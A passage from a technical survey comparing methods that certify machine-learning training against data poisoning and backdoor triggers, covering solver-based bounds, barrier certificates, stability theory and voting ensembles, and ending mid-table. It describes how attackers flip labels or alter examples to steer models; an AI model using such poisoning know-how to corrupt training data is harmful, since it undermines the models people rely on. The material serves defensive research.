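If a = 0.9 and b = 1, these place c between 0.8 and 1, whereas the interval for c is [0, 2] for any a and b. With both simplifications, the problem becomes a linear program, which solvers handle efficiently. It also grows, because each product of a weight and an activation needs its own variable for every example in the batch.

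### One step, several steps or the whole run

MIBP-Cert solves each update exactly, draws a new parameter box, and starts the next update from that box. AGT's solver version can instead combine several updates, or the whole run, into one problem and draw a box only after the last update in that problem.

Sosnin and colleagues compared these choices on a linear model with 10 parameters, trained for 14 updates on 128 points from the half-circle data, with an attacker who can flip one label. The table gives the total width of the ten parameter intervals, with the running time in seconds in brackets. Plain interval arithmetic gave a total width of 339.7 in 2.2 seconds.

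| Updates per problem | Both simplifications | Only yes-or-no variables relaxed | Only products relaxed | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 311.3 (66) | 296.4 (4,418) | 207.5 (355) | 198.5 (290) |
| 3 | 275.4 (60) | 244.8 (28,954) | 78.2 (37,849) | 79.0 (54,192) |
| 5 | 243.7 (86) | 233.5 (30,689) | 55.8 (58,724) | 52.2 (54,634) |
| 7 | 228.5 (105) | 220.7 (25,170) | 65.5 (66,705) | 65.1 (67,847) |
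| 14 (whole run) | 207.7 (157) | 201.9 (33,157) | 16.6 (9,020) | 15.3 (3,240) |

Exact arithmetic inside each update made the box 1.7 times narrower. Removing the intermediate boxes made it another 13 times narrower. This agrees with the three-parameter example, where the box grew even though every update was exact.

Solving the whole run exactly took 54 minutes, while using windows of three to seven updates took 15 to 19 hours. This is partly because the whole run needs only 20 problems, two for each parameter, while windows of three updates need 100. The whole-run problems were also easier, averaging under three minutes each compared with nine. In the whole run, the solver only has to choose which label to flip. In a later window, training can also start anywhere in a ten-dimensional box, which probably explains most of the difference in time per problem.

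Some of the window results are looser than they should be. With windows of three updates, the exact method gave a wider box than the version with relaxed products, which is impossible if the solver finishes every problem. Sosnin and colleagues limited the solver to an hour per problem, so it must have run out of time on some of them.

The experiment shows where the slack comes from, but it does not justify using a solver on this task. With one label flip there are only 129 possible datasets, and it is quick to retrain a 10-parameter model on all of them, as Sosnin and colleagues also did.

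### What MIBP-Cert could certify

Lorenz and colleagues tested MIBP-Cert on small tabular datasets, including Iris, which contains measurements of flowers of three species, and a breast cancer dataset with 30 measurements per patient. The attacker could change every feature of every training example by up to ε. The networks had two layers, with 20 neurons in the hidden layer.

| Dataset | Limit ε | Certified accuracy, FullCert | Certified accuracy, MIBP-Cert |
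|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Moons | 0.0001 | 83.9% | 83.3% |
| Two-Moons | 0.001 | 82.2% | 82.0% |
| Two-Moons | 0.01 | 71.5% | 81.4% |
| Iris, two species | 0.1 | 88% | 100% |
| Iris, two species | 0.2 | 76% | 92% |
| Iris, two species | 0.3 | 20% | 40% |
| Iris, three species | 0.01 | 68% | 72% |
| Iris, three species | 0.02 | 64% | 68% |
| Breast cancer | 0.001 | 83% | 94% |
| Breast cancer | 0.01 | 38% | 51% |

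The solver makes little difference against a weak attacker and more against a strong one, as one would expect if intervals become looser as the attacker gets stronger. The Iris test sets contain only 25 flowers, so the four-point gain on the three-species task corresponds to a single flower. On Two-Moons at ε = 0.01, AGT with CROWN certified 69.0%.

Lorenz and colleagues also claim that MIBP-Cert's results vary much less between random seeds than FullCert's, with standard deviations of 0.05 and 3.6 on Two-Moons at ε = 0.0001. These two figures are almost certainly in different units. The test set has 200 points, so every run's accuracy is a multiple of half a percentage point, and runs that average 83.3% must have a standard deviation of at least 0.24 points. The 0.05 is probably a fraction, meaning 5 points. At ε = 0.01 the standard deviations are 6 points for MIBP-Cert and 11.2 for FullCert,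 a real but proportionally smaller advantage.

The other advantage of a solver is that it can handle logical conditions. In the health survey of adults over 50, an answer on a five-point scale becomes five yes-or-no variables, exactly one of which is 1. Separate intervals could not enforce this and would allow a person to give all five answers at once. When Lorenz and colleagues let every missing answer in the survey take any valid value, 95.8% of predictions were certified stable and certified accuracy was 53.5%. In another test, where people might have rated their mental health one grade too high, the figures were 91.5% and 50.7%. For about one person in twelve, then, the software could not rule out that overly positive answers in the training data had changed the prediction.

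The tighter bounds take much longer to compute. On Two-Moons at ε = 0.0001, an epoch, which is a single update, took 19 seconds, compared with 0.01 seconds for FullCert. Each update involves 204 problems, each with about 2,200 yes-or-no variables according to Lorenz and colleagues' formula. The solver rarely has to explore many combinations, but the number depends heavily on how much the attacker can change the data. Over the first two updates with batches of 100, it explored 116 branches at ε = 0.01 and 174,552 at ε = 0.1.

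In Lorenz and colleagues' measurements, training time rose faster than the number of parameters, although they write that the two correspond roughly. Going from 5 to 30 hidden neurons multiplied the parameters by 5.6, from 27 to 152, and the time for one epoch by 37, from 0.75 to 27.7 seconds. They expect better engineering to help, as it did for methods that certify trained networks.

### How the two groups describe each other's work

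Sosnin and colleagues describe FullCert and MIBP-Cert as a "subset" of AGT. They credit MIBP-Cert with introducing the mixed-integer formulation, but say that it covers only bounded changes to all training examples and only one update per optimisation problem. They are right about the updates. Their description of the changes fits MIBP-Cert's experiments on numerical data but not its survey experiments, in which only some answers could change. MIBP-Cert's definitions also allow a limit on the number of altered examples.

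Lorenz and colleagues say that only their method supports complex conditions and keeps the bounds stable during training. They compare it with the 2024 version of AGT, which had no solver. The 2025 version could accept the same logical conditions, although Sosnin and colleagues write out only their three perturbation models. Lorenz and colleagues also say that AGT supports a limited number of altered examples only if the whole dataset forms one batch, but AGT's budget per batch covers n altered examples in the whole dataset for any batch size. Exact updates do not guarantee stable bounds, because a redrawn box can still grow.

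When AGT's solver version uses one update per problem and no simplifications, it does essentially the same calculation as MIBP-Cert. AGT also covers windows of several updates and whole training runs, while MIBP-Cert has been used to model more kinds of data error.

### Verifying a whole run exactly

The exact whole-run calculation still ends by enclosing the parameters in a box. In 2026, Sosnin and colleagues published a method that removes this box by including the test set in the same optimisation problem. An extra yes-or-no variable for each test example represents the model's prediction, and the solver maximises the number of errors. The result is the true worst case because the attacker must use a single poisoned dataset against the whole test set.

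The models were all linear, and the solver had an hour on eight processor threads for each problem. On half-circle data with 100 training points and 40 test points, it proved that it had found the worst attack only for budgets of fewer than six flipped labels, but it still gave a sound bound for larger budgets.

Exhaustive retraining alone gives exact answers for up to about four flips, so the solver extended this by roughly one flip. The solver is more useful when the attacker can make continuous changes. On a diabetes-progression regression task, it found the worst attack that moves 50 of 320 labels by up to 0.5. The attack made the training loss oscillate instead of settling.

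Sosnin and colleagues report that earlier incomplete methods certified 0% accuracy in all of these settings, which they attribute to the small datasets. They conclude that their bounds are never weaker than those of earlier methods, even when the solver runs out of time. Their argument supports this for the method that supplies the solver's starting constants, but not for every other method. In their 2025 comparison, for example, the linear relaxation of the whole run gave a wider box (207.7) than exact single updates (198.5).

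Their claim to the first sound and complete method also needs a qualification, because *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch et al., 2024) had already claimed the first exact poisoning certificate for neural networks. Its method does not model the updates. As a network becomes infinitely wide, training it with a regularised hinge loss becomes equivalent to training a support vector machine, a classifier whose optimum satisfies a known set of equations. The method puts these equations into a mixed-integer linear program that also chooses which labels to flip. The program needs three yes-or-no variables for each labelled example, and its size does not depend on the length of training.

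The certificate is exact for infinitely wide networks. It holds with high probability for a wide finite network, but may not apply to a narrow one. Sosnin and colleagues raise this objection in their 2026 paper, which presents a method that describes a specific finite run exactly. They have so far demonstrated their method only on linear models, whereas the certificate has handled graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations.

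### How hard the problem is in principle

Lorenz and colleagues claim that computing tight bounds on the final parameters is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, and so probably harder than the NP-complete problems. They cite *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023), but the theorem there is about finding parameters that make a ReLU network robust to every small change to one input at test time. It does not involve poisoned data or a training run.

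The difference matters because the theorem of Marro and Lombardi concerns a problem with two layers, which is whether there exist parameters such that the prediction stays the same for all altered inputs. Poisoning a fixed training run has only one layer, because the attacker's choice of dataset determines the final model. A proposed attack can be checked by running the training once, so finding an attack is in NP for runs of reasonable length on a computer with fixed precision. Proving that no attack exists is in the complementary class, coNP. Training would add a second layer if it had to find the exact optimum of a complicated loss, but gradient descent does not do that.

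Certifying training against a backdoor is at least as hard as certifying a finished network, which is the special case where the attacker changes nothing during training. Marro and Lombardi prove that certifying a finished ReLU network is coNP-complete.

*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) proves a hardness result about poisoning itself. The attacker flips labels and knows only that the victim will use a linear classifier. It is NP-complete to decide whether fewer than k flips can make the data consistent with some linear classifier that gives a chosen test input the attacker's label.

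The proof turns vertex cover, a problem known to be hard, into a poisoning problem. In vertex cover, the task is to decide whether fewer than k points of a graph can touch all of its lines. Each point becomes a training example with label −1, and each line becomes an example with label 1 that combines its two end points and one extra feature. The test input has only the extra feature, and the attacker wants it to be labelled −1. The extra feature must then count against label 1, so a line's example can keep its label only if the attacker flips the label of at least one of the line's end points. The smallest set of flips that works is therefore the smallest vertex cover.

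The printed proof omits the constant term in a linear classifier. If every weight is 1 and the constant is −1.5, the test input gets the label −1 without any flips. Adding k all-zero training examples with label 1 fixes the proof by preventing the constant from being negative, so the theorem still holds.

This result does not cover a specific run of gradient descent either, because it allows any classifier that fits the data. It also describes the worst case, and real datasets can be easier. Gupta and colleagues split the training set into parts, use a solver to find the fewest label flips needed in each part, and add up these numbers. The total is a lower bound on the flips needed for the whole set, since a classifier that fits all the poisoned data also fits every part. In a dataset of handwritten digits, they found a 0 that a linear classifier could label as a 4 after two label flips among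 thousands of training examples.

### Barrier certificates

All the methods so far follow the parameters from one update to the next. Control engineers can prove that a system stays safe without tracking where it goes. They look for a barrier certificate, a function B of the system's state with three properties. B is at most 0 at every possible starting point, it is positive at every unsafe point, and no single step can take the system from a point where B is at most 0 to one where it is positive. If such a function exists, the system can never become unsafe, however long it runs.

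The one-parameter example from the discussion of widening bounds has a simple barrier. Training starts at θ = 1, and each update replaces θ with 0.9θ + 0.1x, where the attacker picks x between −0.01 and 0.01. Take

B(θ) = (θ − 1)(θ + 0.01),

which is at most 0 exactly when θ lies between −0.01 and 1. From anywhere in that range, the next value lies between −0.01 and 0.901, so θ never leaves the range.

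Taheri, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Certificates for Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks*, apply this idea to neural networks. The state is the network's full set of parameters, and the unsafe points are models whose test accuracy has dropped by more than a chosen amount. Nobody can write down a suitable B for a real network, so the researchers train a second neural network to act as B. They retrain the original model thousands of times on poisoned data, label each final model as safe or unsafe, and penalise the second network wherever it breaks one of the three conditions.

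The guarantee is probabilistic because Taheri and colleagues check the conditions on fresh random runs. They say that checking them for every parameter value and every attack is intractable. If more than about 0.5% of runs broke a condition, the chance of 1,800 random runs all passing would be at most about 1 in 10,000. They therefore state a violation probability of 0.005 with 99.99% confidence. In their other main experiments, the violation probability was between 0.006 and 0.015.

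This guarantee is much weaker than a sound certificate. The random runs simulate published attacks that the researchers chose, but a real attacker does not pick an attack at random. An attack that is rare in or absent from the sample can succeed without contradicting the guarantee. The software also collects only the parameters at the start and end of each run, so it does not test the condition on single updates.

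The definition of safety could also miss an attack that keeps the model from learning anything. Untrained parameters count as safe because a clean run does no better at the start of training. The same parameters would be a failure at the end of training, but B depends only on the parameters, so its value would be the same. The model could therefore still be on the safe side of the barrier.

The reported limits are far larger than those of the deterministic methods. For a convolutional network on MNIST, with every training image open to attack, Taheri and colleagues report that accuracy stays at 90% or above for changes of up to 0.13 per pixel. The simulated attacks pushed accuracy below 90% only beyond 0.14. FullCert's limit for telling 1s from 7s was 0.0001, with a certified accuracy of 60%. These numbers are a poor guide to which method is tighter, because FullCert's figure covers every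 attack within its limit, while the barrier's figure, which took 5,800 training runs to produce, describes the attacks in the sample.

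## Stability of gradient descent as a bound on poisoning

Boxes, solvers and barrier functions all require a computation over the training run. For some models, a short proof instead bounds how far poisoning can move the parameters, and the developer can evaluate the bound before training starts. The proof comes from work in learning theory on why trained models do well on unseen examples. One explanation is that a model cannot have memorised its data if changing any single training example barely changes the model.

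### Uniform stability

Uniform stability is a bound on how much a learner's loss on any example can change when one training example changes. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, applied this older idea to stochastic gradient descent. Write ℓ(θ; z) for the loss of the model with parameters θ on example z, and take two datasets D and D′ of N examples that differ in a single example. Training is ε-uniformly stable if, for every such pair and every z,

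E[ℓ(M(D); z) − ℓ(M(D′); z)] ≤ ε.

E denotes the average over the random choices made during training, such as the order of the examples.

Hardt and colleagues prove that if training is ε-uniformly stable, the expected gap between the loss on the training data and the loss on new data from the same source is at most ε. A training example differs from a new one only because training has used it, and stability limits how much that can change the loss. Their definition of stability considers swapping any one training example for any other, which is what an attacker with a budget of one can do in the replacement model, although they were not studying attacks.

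### What the theorem assumes

The main theorem has four premises, three about the loss on every example and one about the learning rate.

- The loss is L-Lipschitz, which means that its gradient is never longer than L. One example can then move the parameters by at most αL in an update, and two models a distance d apart have losses that differ by at most Ld.
- The loss is β-smooth, which means that the gradients at two parameter vectors differ by at most β times the distance between the vectors.
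- The learning rate α is at most 2/β.
- The loss is convex, which means that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph.

Logistic regression, the standard linear classifier for two classes, can meet all four premises. With labels y of 1 and −1, its loss is ln(1 + exp(−y θ·x)), where θ·x is the score. The gradient is never longer than the input x, and the second derivative in any direction is at most a quarter of the input's squared length. If no input is longer than 1, then L = 1, β = 1/4, and the learning rate can be as high as 8. Linear regression with squared error fails the Lipschitz premise because its gradient grows with the error. Hinge loss fails the smoothness premise because it has a kink.

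Even when a loss is convex, a gradient update can jump across a kink and move two models further apart. For example, the loss |θ| has a kink at 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, one update moves models at 0.01 and −0.01 to −0.09 and 0.09, which are nine times as far apart.

### A convex update never pushes two models apart

With one parameter, the gradients at two values of θ differ by s times the gap between the values, where s is at least 0 because the loss is convex and at most β because it is smooth. Updating both values on the same example therefore multiplies the gap by 1 − αs. If the step size α is at most 2/β, this factor lies between −1 and 1, so the gap cannot grow.

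With many parameters, let g = ∇ℓ(θ) − ∇ℓ(θ′) be the difference between the gradients at two parameter vectors. Expanding the square gives the squared distance after one update:

‖θ − θ′‖² − 2α g·(θ − θ′) + α²‖g‖².

The last term pushes the vectors apart. For a convex and β-smooth loss, the middle term makes up for it because

g·(θ − θ′) ≥ ‖g‖²/β.

Substituting this gives a new squared distance of at most ‖θ − θ′‖² − α(2/β − α)‖g‖². When α ≤ 2/β, the factor 2/β − α is nonnegative, so the distance cannot grow.

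Hardt and colleagues take the inequality for g as a known fact. It can be proved using the function φ(u) = ℓ(u) − ∇ℓ(θ′)·u, which is convex and has zero gradient at θ′, so θ′ minimizes it. The gradient of φ at θ is g, and because the loss is smooth, a gradient step from θ with learning rate 1/β lowers φ by at least ‖g‖²/(2β). Since φ cannot fall below φ(θ′), φ(θ) − φ(θ′) is at least that much. Swapping θ and θ′ gives a second inequality, and adding the two cancels the losses and leaves the inequality for g.

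Without smoothness, convexity still keeps the middle term from pushing the vectors apart, but the last term can add up to 4α²L² to the squared distance at every update. With α = 0.1 and L = 1, 1,000 updates on identical data could then separate two models by 6.3. *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses* (Bassily, Feldman and colleagues, 2020) proves lower bounds showing that gradient descent can be inherently less stable on losses with kinks, so the larger bound is not just a weakness of the proof.

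### The bounds for three kinds of loss

Hardt and colleagues derive the following bounds for updates on one example at a time, where T is the number of updates and αₜ is the learning rate at update t.

| Loss | Learning rate | ε is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Convex | αₜ ≤ 2/β | (2L²/N) · Σαₜ |
| Strongly convex, with curvature at least γ | Constant, α ≤ 1/β | 2L²/(γN) |
| Non-convex, with values between 0 and 1 | αₜ ≤ c/t, never rising | (1 + 1/(βc))/(N − 1) · (2cL²)^(1/(βc+1)) · T^(βc/(βc+1)) |

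In the convex case, the distance between the two runs' parameters can grow only when an update uses the altered example, and then by at most 2αₜL. Each update uses that example with probability 1/N. Summing over all updates bounds the expected distance, and multiplying that bound by L bounds the expected difference in loss.

A strongly convex loss curves upwards by at least γ in every direction, so each update shrinks the distance between two models by a factor of 1 − αγ. Earlier differences therefore diminish, and the bound does not depend on the length of training. The theorem restricts the parameters to a bounded region, because the gradients of a strongly convex loss would otherwise grow without limit. The printed proof takes the factor 1 − αγ from a lemma that yields only 1 − αγ/2, which would double the bound. The factor is still correct. Subtracting (γ/2)‖θ‖² from the loss leaves a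 convex loss, and the original update is 1 − αγ times an update on that remaining loss, which cannot increase the distance between two models.

### From one replaced example to k poisoned ones

The averages disappear if the order of the data is fixed, as in AGT. Under the convex result for updates on single examples, replacing example i then changes the loss by at most 2L² times the sum of the learning rates at the updates that use i (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, 2026, *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*).

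The same argument extends to batches and to k altered examples. Compare a run on the developer's dataset with a run on a poisoned version, using the same starting point and batches of b examples. Suppose m examples in a batch differ between the runs. The other b − m contribute a step on a convex loss, with an effective learning rate no higher than α, so their part of the update does not increase the distance. The m altered examples have gradients no longer than L in either run, so they add at most 2αLm/b. Over one epoch, the values of m add up to k. After E epochs,

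distance between the two models ≤ 2αLkE/b.

The same bound covers removal, because dropping m examples changes the average gradient of a batch by at most 2Lm/b.

For example, take logistic regression with inputs no longer than 1, a learning rate of 0.1, batches of 500, ten epochs, and ten poisoned examples. The distance is at most

2 × 0.1 × 1 × 10 × 10 / 500 = 0.04.

If two parameter vectors are 0.04 apart, their scores for any input differ by at most 0.04 times the input's length. Every test input with a score above 0.04 or below −0.04 therefore keeps its class. Logistic regression converts a score of 0.04 into a probability of 51%, so the certificate fails only for inputs with a predicted probability between 49% and 51%. With 250 poisoned examples, the required score rises to 1, or a probability of 73%.

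Flipping a label changes the gradient of the logistic loss by exactly the input's length, which is at most 1 instead of 2, so the bound halves and ten flips move the model by at most 0.02. A backdoor attacker also shifts the test input by a trigger, which can change the score by up to the trigger's length times ‖θ‖. For ‖θ‖ = 5 and a trigger of length 0.01, the required score rises from 0.04 to 0.09.

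For some losses the distance bound is exact. If the loss is zθ, with z between −L and L, replacing k examples with z = L by examples with z = −L shifts θ by an additional 2αLk/b each epoch. A tighter bound therefore needs more information about the loss or the data.

Without weight decay, the bound grows in proportion to the number of epochs. Weight decay, which adds a penalty (μ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss, keeps the bound below a fixed value because each update shrinks the distance by a factor of 1 − αμ. With μ = 0.1 and 50,000 training examples, the distance in the logistic example never exceeds 0.0064, however many epochs the developer runs. Weight decay also shrinks the scores, so fewer inputs may clear the margin than one would expect from this distance alone.

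### A ball instead of a box

The distance bound confines the parameters to a ball around the developer's own model, and the ball's radius does not depend on the number of parameters. A box that lets each weight change by up to 0.04 is a much weaker constraint than a ball of radius 0.04. For an input of length 1 spread evenly over 10,000 features, the score can change by up to 4 within the box but only 0.04 within the ball.

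The ball also avoids the wrapping effect for convex losses. In the earlier example with three parameters, drawing a new box after every exact update gave a radius of 2,200 after 100 updates. A ball that encloses the starting box has a radius of 1.73 and shrinks by at least 1% per update, so its radius after 100 updates is 0.63, compared with a true radius of 0.49.

Unlike AGT's budget per batch, k counts altered examples in the whole dataset, however they fall into batches.

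The advantage of the box is that the software computes it from the actual data, whereas L has to cover every possible example at every parameter value. Late in training, the gradients of most clean examples are far shorter than L. A developer can avoid part of this slack by measuring the gradients of their own examples during their own run and using L only for the attacker's replacements. This replaces 2L with L plus the average length of the k largest measured gradients, which at best halves the bound.

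### Exponential growth without convexity

Neural networks do not have convex losses, and smoothness alone guarantees only that an update multiplies the distance between two runs by at most 1 + αβ. The bound therefore grows exponentially, as in the interval recursion, with β in place of the box's growth factor. Suppose β = 1 and all ten altered examples in the logistic setting fall into the first of 1,000 batches. The distance bound starts at 0.004, grows by 10% per update, and ends near 9 × 10³⁸, although two runs of 1,000 updates with gradients no longer than 1 can be at most 200 apart.

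Hardt and colleagues avoid this by relying on a falling learning rate and a random order of examples. The two runs are identical until the altered example comes up, which probably does not happen early. By then, the learning rate is too low to amplify the difference between the runs much. With a million examples, a million updates, and β, c and L all equal to 1, their theorem gives ε = 0.0028.

This protection disappears if the attacker knows the order. Altering the first example can put the two models up to 2 apart, and later updates can raise the bound to about a million, although the learning rates are too small for any two runs to end more than 29 apart. Full-batch gradient descent uses every example in its first update, so it lacks this protection even without an attacker, and Hardt and colleagues point out that it is not uniformly stable on non-convex losses. For example, the loss (θ²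 − 1)²/4 has minima at 1 and −1 and a local maximum at 0. If a run starts at 0, even a tiny first nudge determines which minimum it reaches.

Real networks appear much more stable than the worst case. Hardt and colleagues trained image classifiers and a recurrent language model in pairs, using the same random seed and datasets that differed in one randomly chosen example. The distance between the two models grew sublinearly with the number of updates. For AlexNet, an image classifier, substituting an example at the start of each epoch separated the models considerably more than substituting one at the end. The substituted examples were ordinary and in random positions, so the experiments do not measure what an attacker could do.

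### Small average changes can hide a complete takeover

A stability bound can be tiny even when one poisoned example controls the model. Suppose a learner picks one of a million training examples at random and gives its label to every input. Replacing one example changes the model with probability one in a million, so if the loss is between 0 and 1, the learner is uniformly stable with ε = 0.000001. But the developer trains one model with one seed, and an attacker who knows the seed can alter the chosen example and determine every prediction.

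The distance bound for convex losses does not have this problem, because with a fixed order it uses an exact count of how often each example appears instead of an average. But if the learning rate falls during training, early examples have more influence than late ones, so the average influence understates the worst case. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker average the influence over all examples when they recover the classical convex bound, although they define stability on a given dataset by the worst example. The average equals the worst case only if every example receives the same total learning rate.

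### Clipping does not make a loss convex

Hardt and colleagues note that clipping gradients directly limits L, but the proof also requires the clipped gradient to behave like the gradient of a convex loss.

This depends on the kind of clipping, even for a linear model. In this example, the loss is the squared error (θ·x − y)²/2 on one data point with x = (2, 1) and y = 0. Two models have parameters (1, −1.1) and (0, 0.6), so they start 1.972 apart. The table shows their distance after one update with a learning rate of 0.1.

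| Treatment of the gradient | Distance after the update |
|---|---|
| No clipping | 1.969 |
| Scaling the whole gradient down to length 1 | 1.972 |
| Clipping each entry to the range from −1 to 1 | 1.998 |

Clipping each gradient entry, as AGT does under replacement, makes the update move the two models farther apart. The unclipped update brings their first weights closer together, but clipping changes both first weights by the same amount, so the gap between them no longer shrinks, while the second weights still move apart.

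Scaling the whole gradient is safe for this model. *Private Gradient Descent for Linear Regression* (2024) explains that the scaled gradients are those of the Huber loss, a convex loss that is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. For other losses that depend only on a linear score, including logistic loss, the scaled gradients are also those of a convex loss. A developer who trains a linear classifier with this kind of clipping can therefore use the clipping limit as L, even if an attacker inserts arbitrary examples. The smoothness premise only has to hold for the examples that the two runs share, which are all in the developer's own dataset.

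Beyond linear models, even scaling the gradient fails in general. According to *When Momentum Helps Polyak–Ruppert Averaging* (2026), a scaled gradient is the gradient of some loss only if the matrix of second derivatives stretches or shrinks the gradient without turning it. A linear model has this property because its gradient always points along the input. Without this property, there is no loss whose convexity the proof could use.

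### Later work on stability and poisoning

Much of the later literature instead studies how well a model generalises when some of its training data is poisoned. In *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025) consider n computers that train a model together, f of which misbehave. For convex losses, poisoned data on those f computers worsens uniform stability by an amount proportional to f/(n − f). If the f computers can instead send arbitrary messages and f is at least n/3, the damage is larger, and it is proportional to the square root of that ratio when f stays clearly below n/2. Such computers can watch the others and change their behaviour during training, whereas poisoned data stays fixed.

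These results do not certify predictions against poisoning. Boudou and colleagues replace one honest example and keep the misbehaving computers in both runs, so they never compare a poisoned model with a clean one. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) also compares two poisoned runs. It finds that poisoning does not change the stability bound, because the proof never uses the content of the examples.

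Theorists of targeted attacks use a measure closer to a certificate, called prediction stability. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (2022) introduces it as a form of algorithmic stability that concerns whether an attacker with a given budget can change the prediction on a test input. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) shows how it combines with ordinary error. If a learner is wrong on 5% of inputs and the attacker can change its prediction on 3%, its error under attack is between 5% and 8%. Both papers prove such limits for learners they design, and neither analyses ordinary gradient descent on a network.

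*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) derives poisoning certificates from the way updates shrink differences. It treats learning as a dynamical system and covers an attacker who adapts to the model during training. In its equations for linear classifiers, each update first multiplies the parameters by a factor below 1, so the influence of old poison fades. The certificates cover only linear classifiers and mean estimation.

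Stability certificates for neural networks have come mainly from training with random noise. Rose and Oprea trace the use of differential privacy to certify accuracy under poisoning to 2019. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) reports such certificates for image classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 after eight epochs of noisy training. These certificates limit how far poisoning can shift the probabilities of the possible models, but not the distance between any two runs. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) addresses momentum, which Hardt and colleagues left as an open problem.

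Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker do the reverse, using AGT's boxes to compute stability. They bound the parameters under one or more replacements, then bound how much the loss can vary over the resulting region. This measures stability only on the observed dataset, so they need another theorem to cover other datasets from the same source. That theorem uses a stability bound that includes datasets far from the observed one but discounts them by distance. With their default discount, the theorem multiplies this bound by about 3.9 for 95% confidence.

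They tested the method on half-circle data, MNIST, ImageNet and classifiers that use the outputs of language models. Their bounds were often orders of magnitude tighter than the sound alternatives, including the formulas of Hardt and colleagues, which suggests that constants fixed in advance make bounds much looser than necessary outside convex problems. The computed bounds loosen with depth and training time, as do the boxes they are computed from. On the half-circle data, the test input with the largest possible change in loss lay far from any real data, so a guarantee for every possible input can be much weaker than one for the inputs a model receives.

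## Certifying ordinary training compared with changing how models are trained

The methods described so far bound how far an attacker could move the parameters in a given training run. The main alternative is to train many models on different parts of the data and take a vote over their predictions. The guarantee then follows from the vote counts and doesn't require analyzing the training computation.

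### One vote per part of the data

Levine and Feizi call their version Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA). It splits the dataset into k separate parts using a hash function, a fixed rule that turns each training example into a number. For images, the hash is the sum of the pixel values. They train one model on each part, and the ensemble predicts the class with the most votes. Ties go to the class that comes first in a fixed order.

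Inserting or deleting one example changes only one part, so it changes at most one model and one vote. This holds however large the models are and however long they train. An example's part must depend only on the example itself, since otherwise one new example could move many others to different parts. Training must also be deterministic, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples within each part and fix the random seed. The examples need not be statistically independent. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) applies the same idea to graphs, where the parts can consist of edges.

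Let n_c be the number of votes for the winning class c. The prediction stays the same for any combination of up to ρ insertions and deletions, where

ρ = (n_c − max over c′ ≠ c of (n_c′ + 1[c′ < c])) / 2, rounded down.

The term 1[c′ < c] is 1 if the rival class c′ comes before c in the order, and so wins ties, and 0 otherwise. The formula divides by 2 because moving one vote from the winner to the rival narrows the gap between them by two votes, as *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) explains.

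Suppose six of ten models vote for cat and four for dog. If ties go to cat, ρ = 1, because cat still wins after one vote switches to dog but loses after two. If ties go to dog, ρ = 0, because a single switched vote makes a 5–5 tie.

Altering an example counts as a deletion plus an insertion, since the altered version may belong to a different part. To cover n altered examples, ρ must be at least 2n. Levine and Feizi avoid this doubling for label flips with a variant that assigns images to parts without using their labels. Because the images are trustworthy in this setting, all the models can also share features learned from the whole unlabelled dataset.

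The table shows some of their results. The last column gives the number of changes at which half of the test images still have a correct, certified prediction. CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

| Dataset and attack | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, insertions and deletions | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
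| MNIST, insertions and deletions | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| MNIST, label flips | 3,000 | 57.7% | 93.9% | 645 |
| CIFAR-10, insertions and deletions | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10, insertions and deletions | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10, label flips | 1,000 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 |

With 3,000 models, each one is trained on about 20 of the 60,000 MNIST digits and is wrong half the time, but their vote is right 93% of the time. Using more models raises the largest possible certificate, which is half the number of models, but leaves each model with less data. On CIFAR-10, the loss of data matters more, and 250 models certify less than 50 models do.

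*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* gets larger certificates by reusing each example in several models according to a fixed scheme. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes n clean examples to learn, no method trained on N examples can tolerate more than roughly N/n poisoned ones. DPA can split the data into N/n parts of n examples each. If the conjecture is true, DPA with the most data-efficient learner is optimal up to a constant factor, so there may not be much room for further improvement.

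### Random subsets and random noise

Bagging trains each model on a random sample of the data, called a bag. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) showed that this old technique provides a poisoning certificate, because a small bag often contains no poisoned examples.

Suppose an attacker has altered 300 of the 60,000 MNIST images, or 0.5%, and each model trains on a bag of 100 random draws. A bag avoids all the poisoned images with probability 0.995¹⁰⁰, which is about 61%. Poisoning can therefore lower the probability that a model votes for a given class by at most about 39 percentage points. With two classes, a class that wins more than about 89% of the votes keeps its majority.

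Nobody can train a model on every possible bag, so the software trains a sample of models and estimates the probabilities from their votes. The certificate therefore holds with high probability, not certainty. *BagFlip* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) uses 1,000 models and a confidence level of 99.9%. The confidence level applies to a fixed number of predictions, after which the developer has to train new models, whereas DPA's models can be reused indefinitely.

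BagFlip adds noise to bagging. After drawing a bag, it randomly flips some features of each example, and sometimes the labels. Suppose every pixel is black or white and keeps its value with probability 0.8. If an attacker changes a pixel from black to white, it comes out white with probability 0.8 instead of 0.2. The distributions of noisy versions of the clean and poisoned images therefore overlap by 40%, so the attacker does not fully control a model even if its bag contains the poisoned image.

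The next table gives certified accuracy on MNIST when the attacker can change one pixel in each poisoned image.

| Share of training images poisoned | Bagging | BagFlip, keeping 80% of pixels |
|---|---|---|
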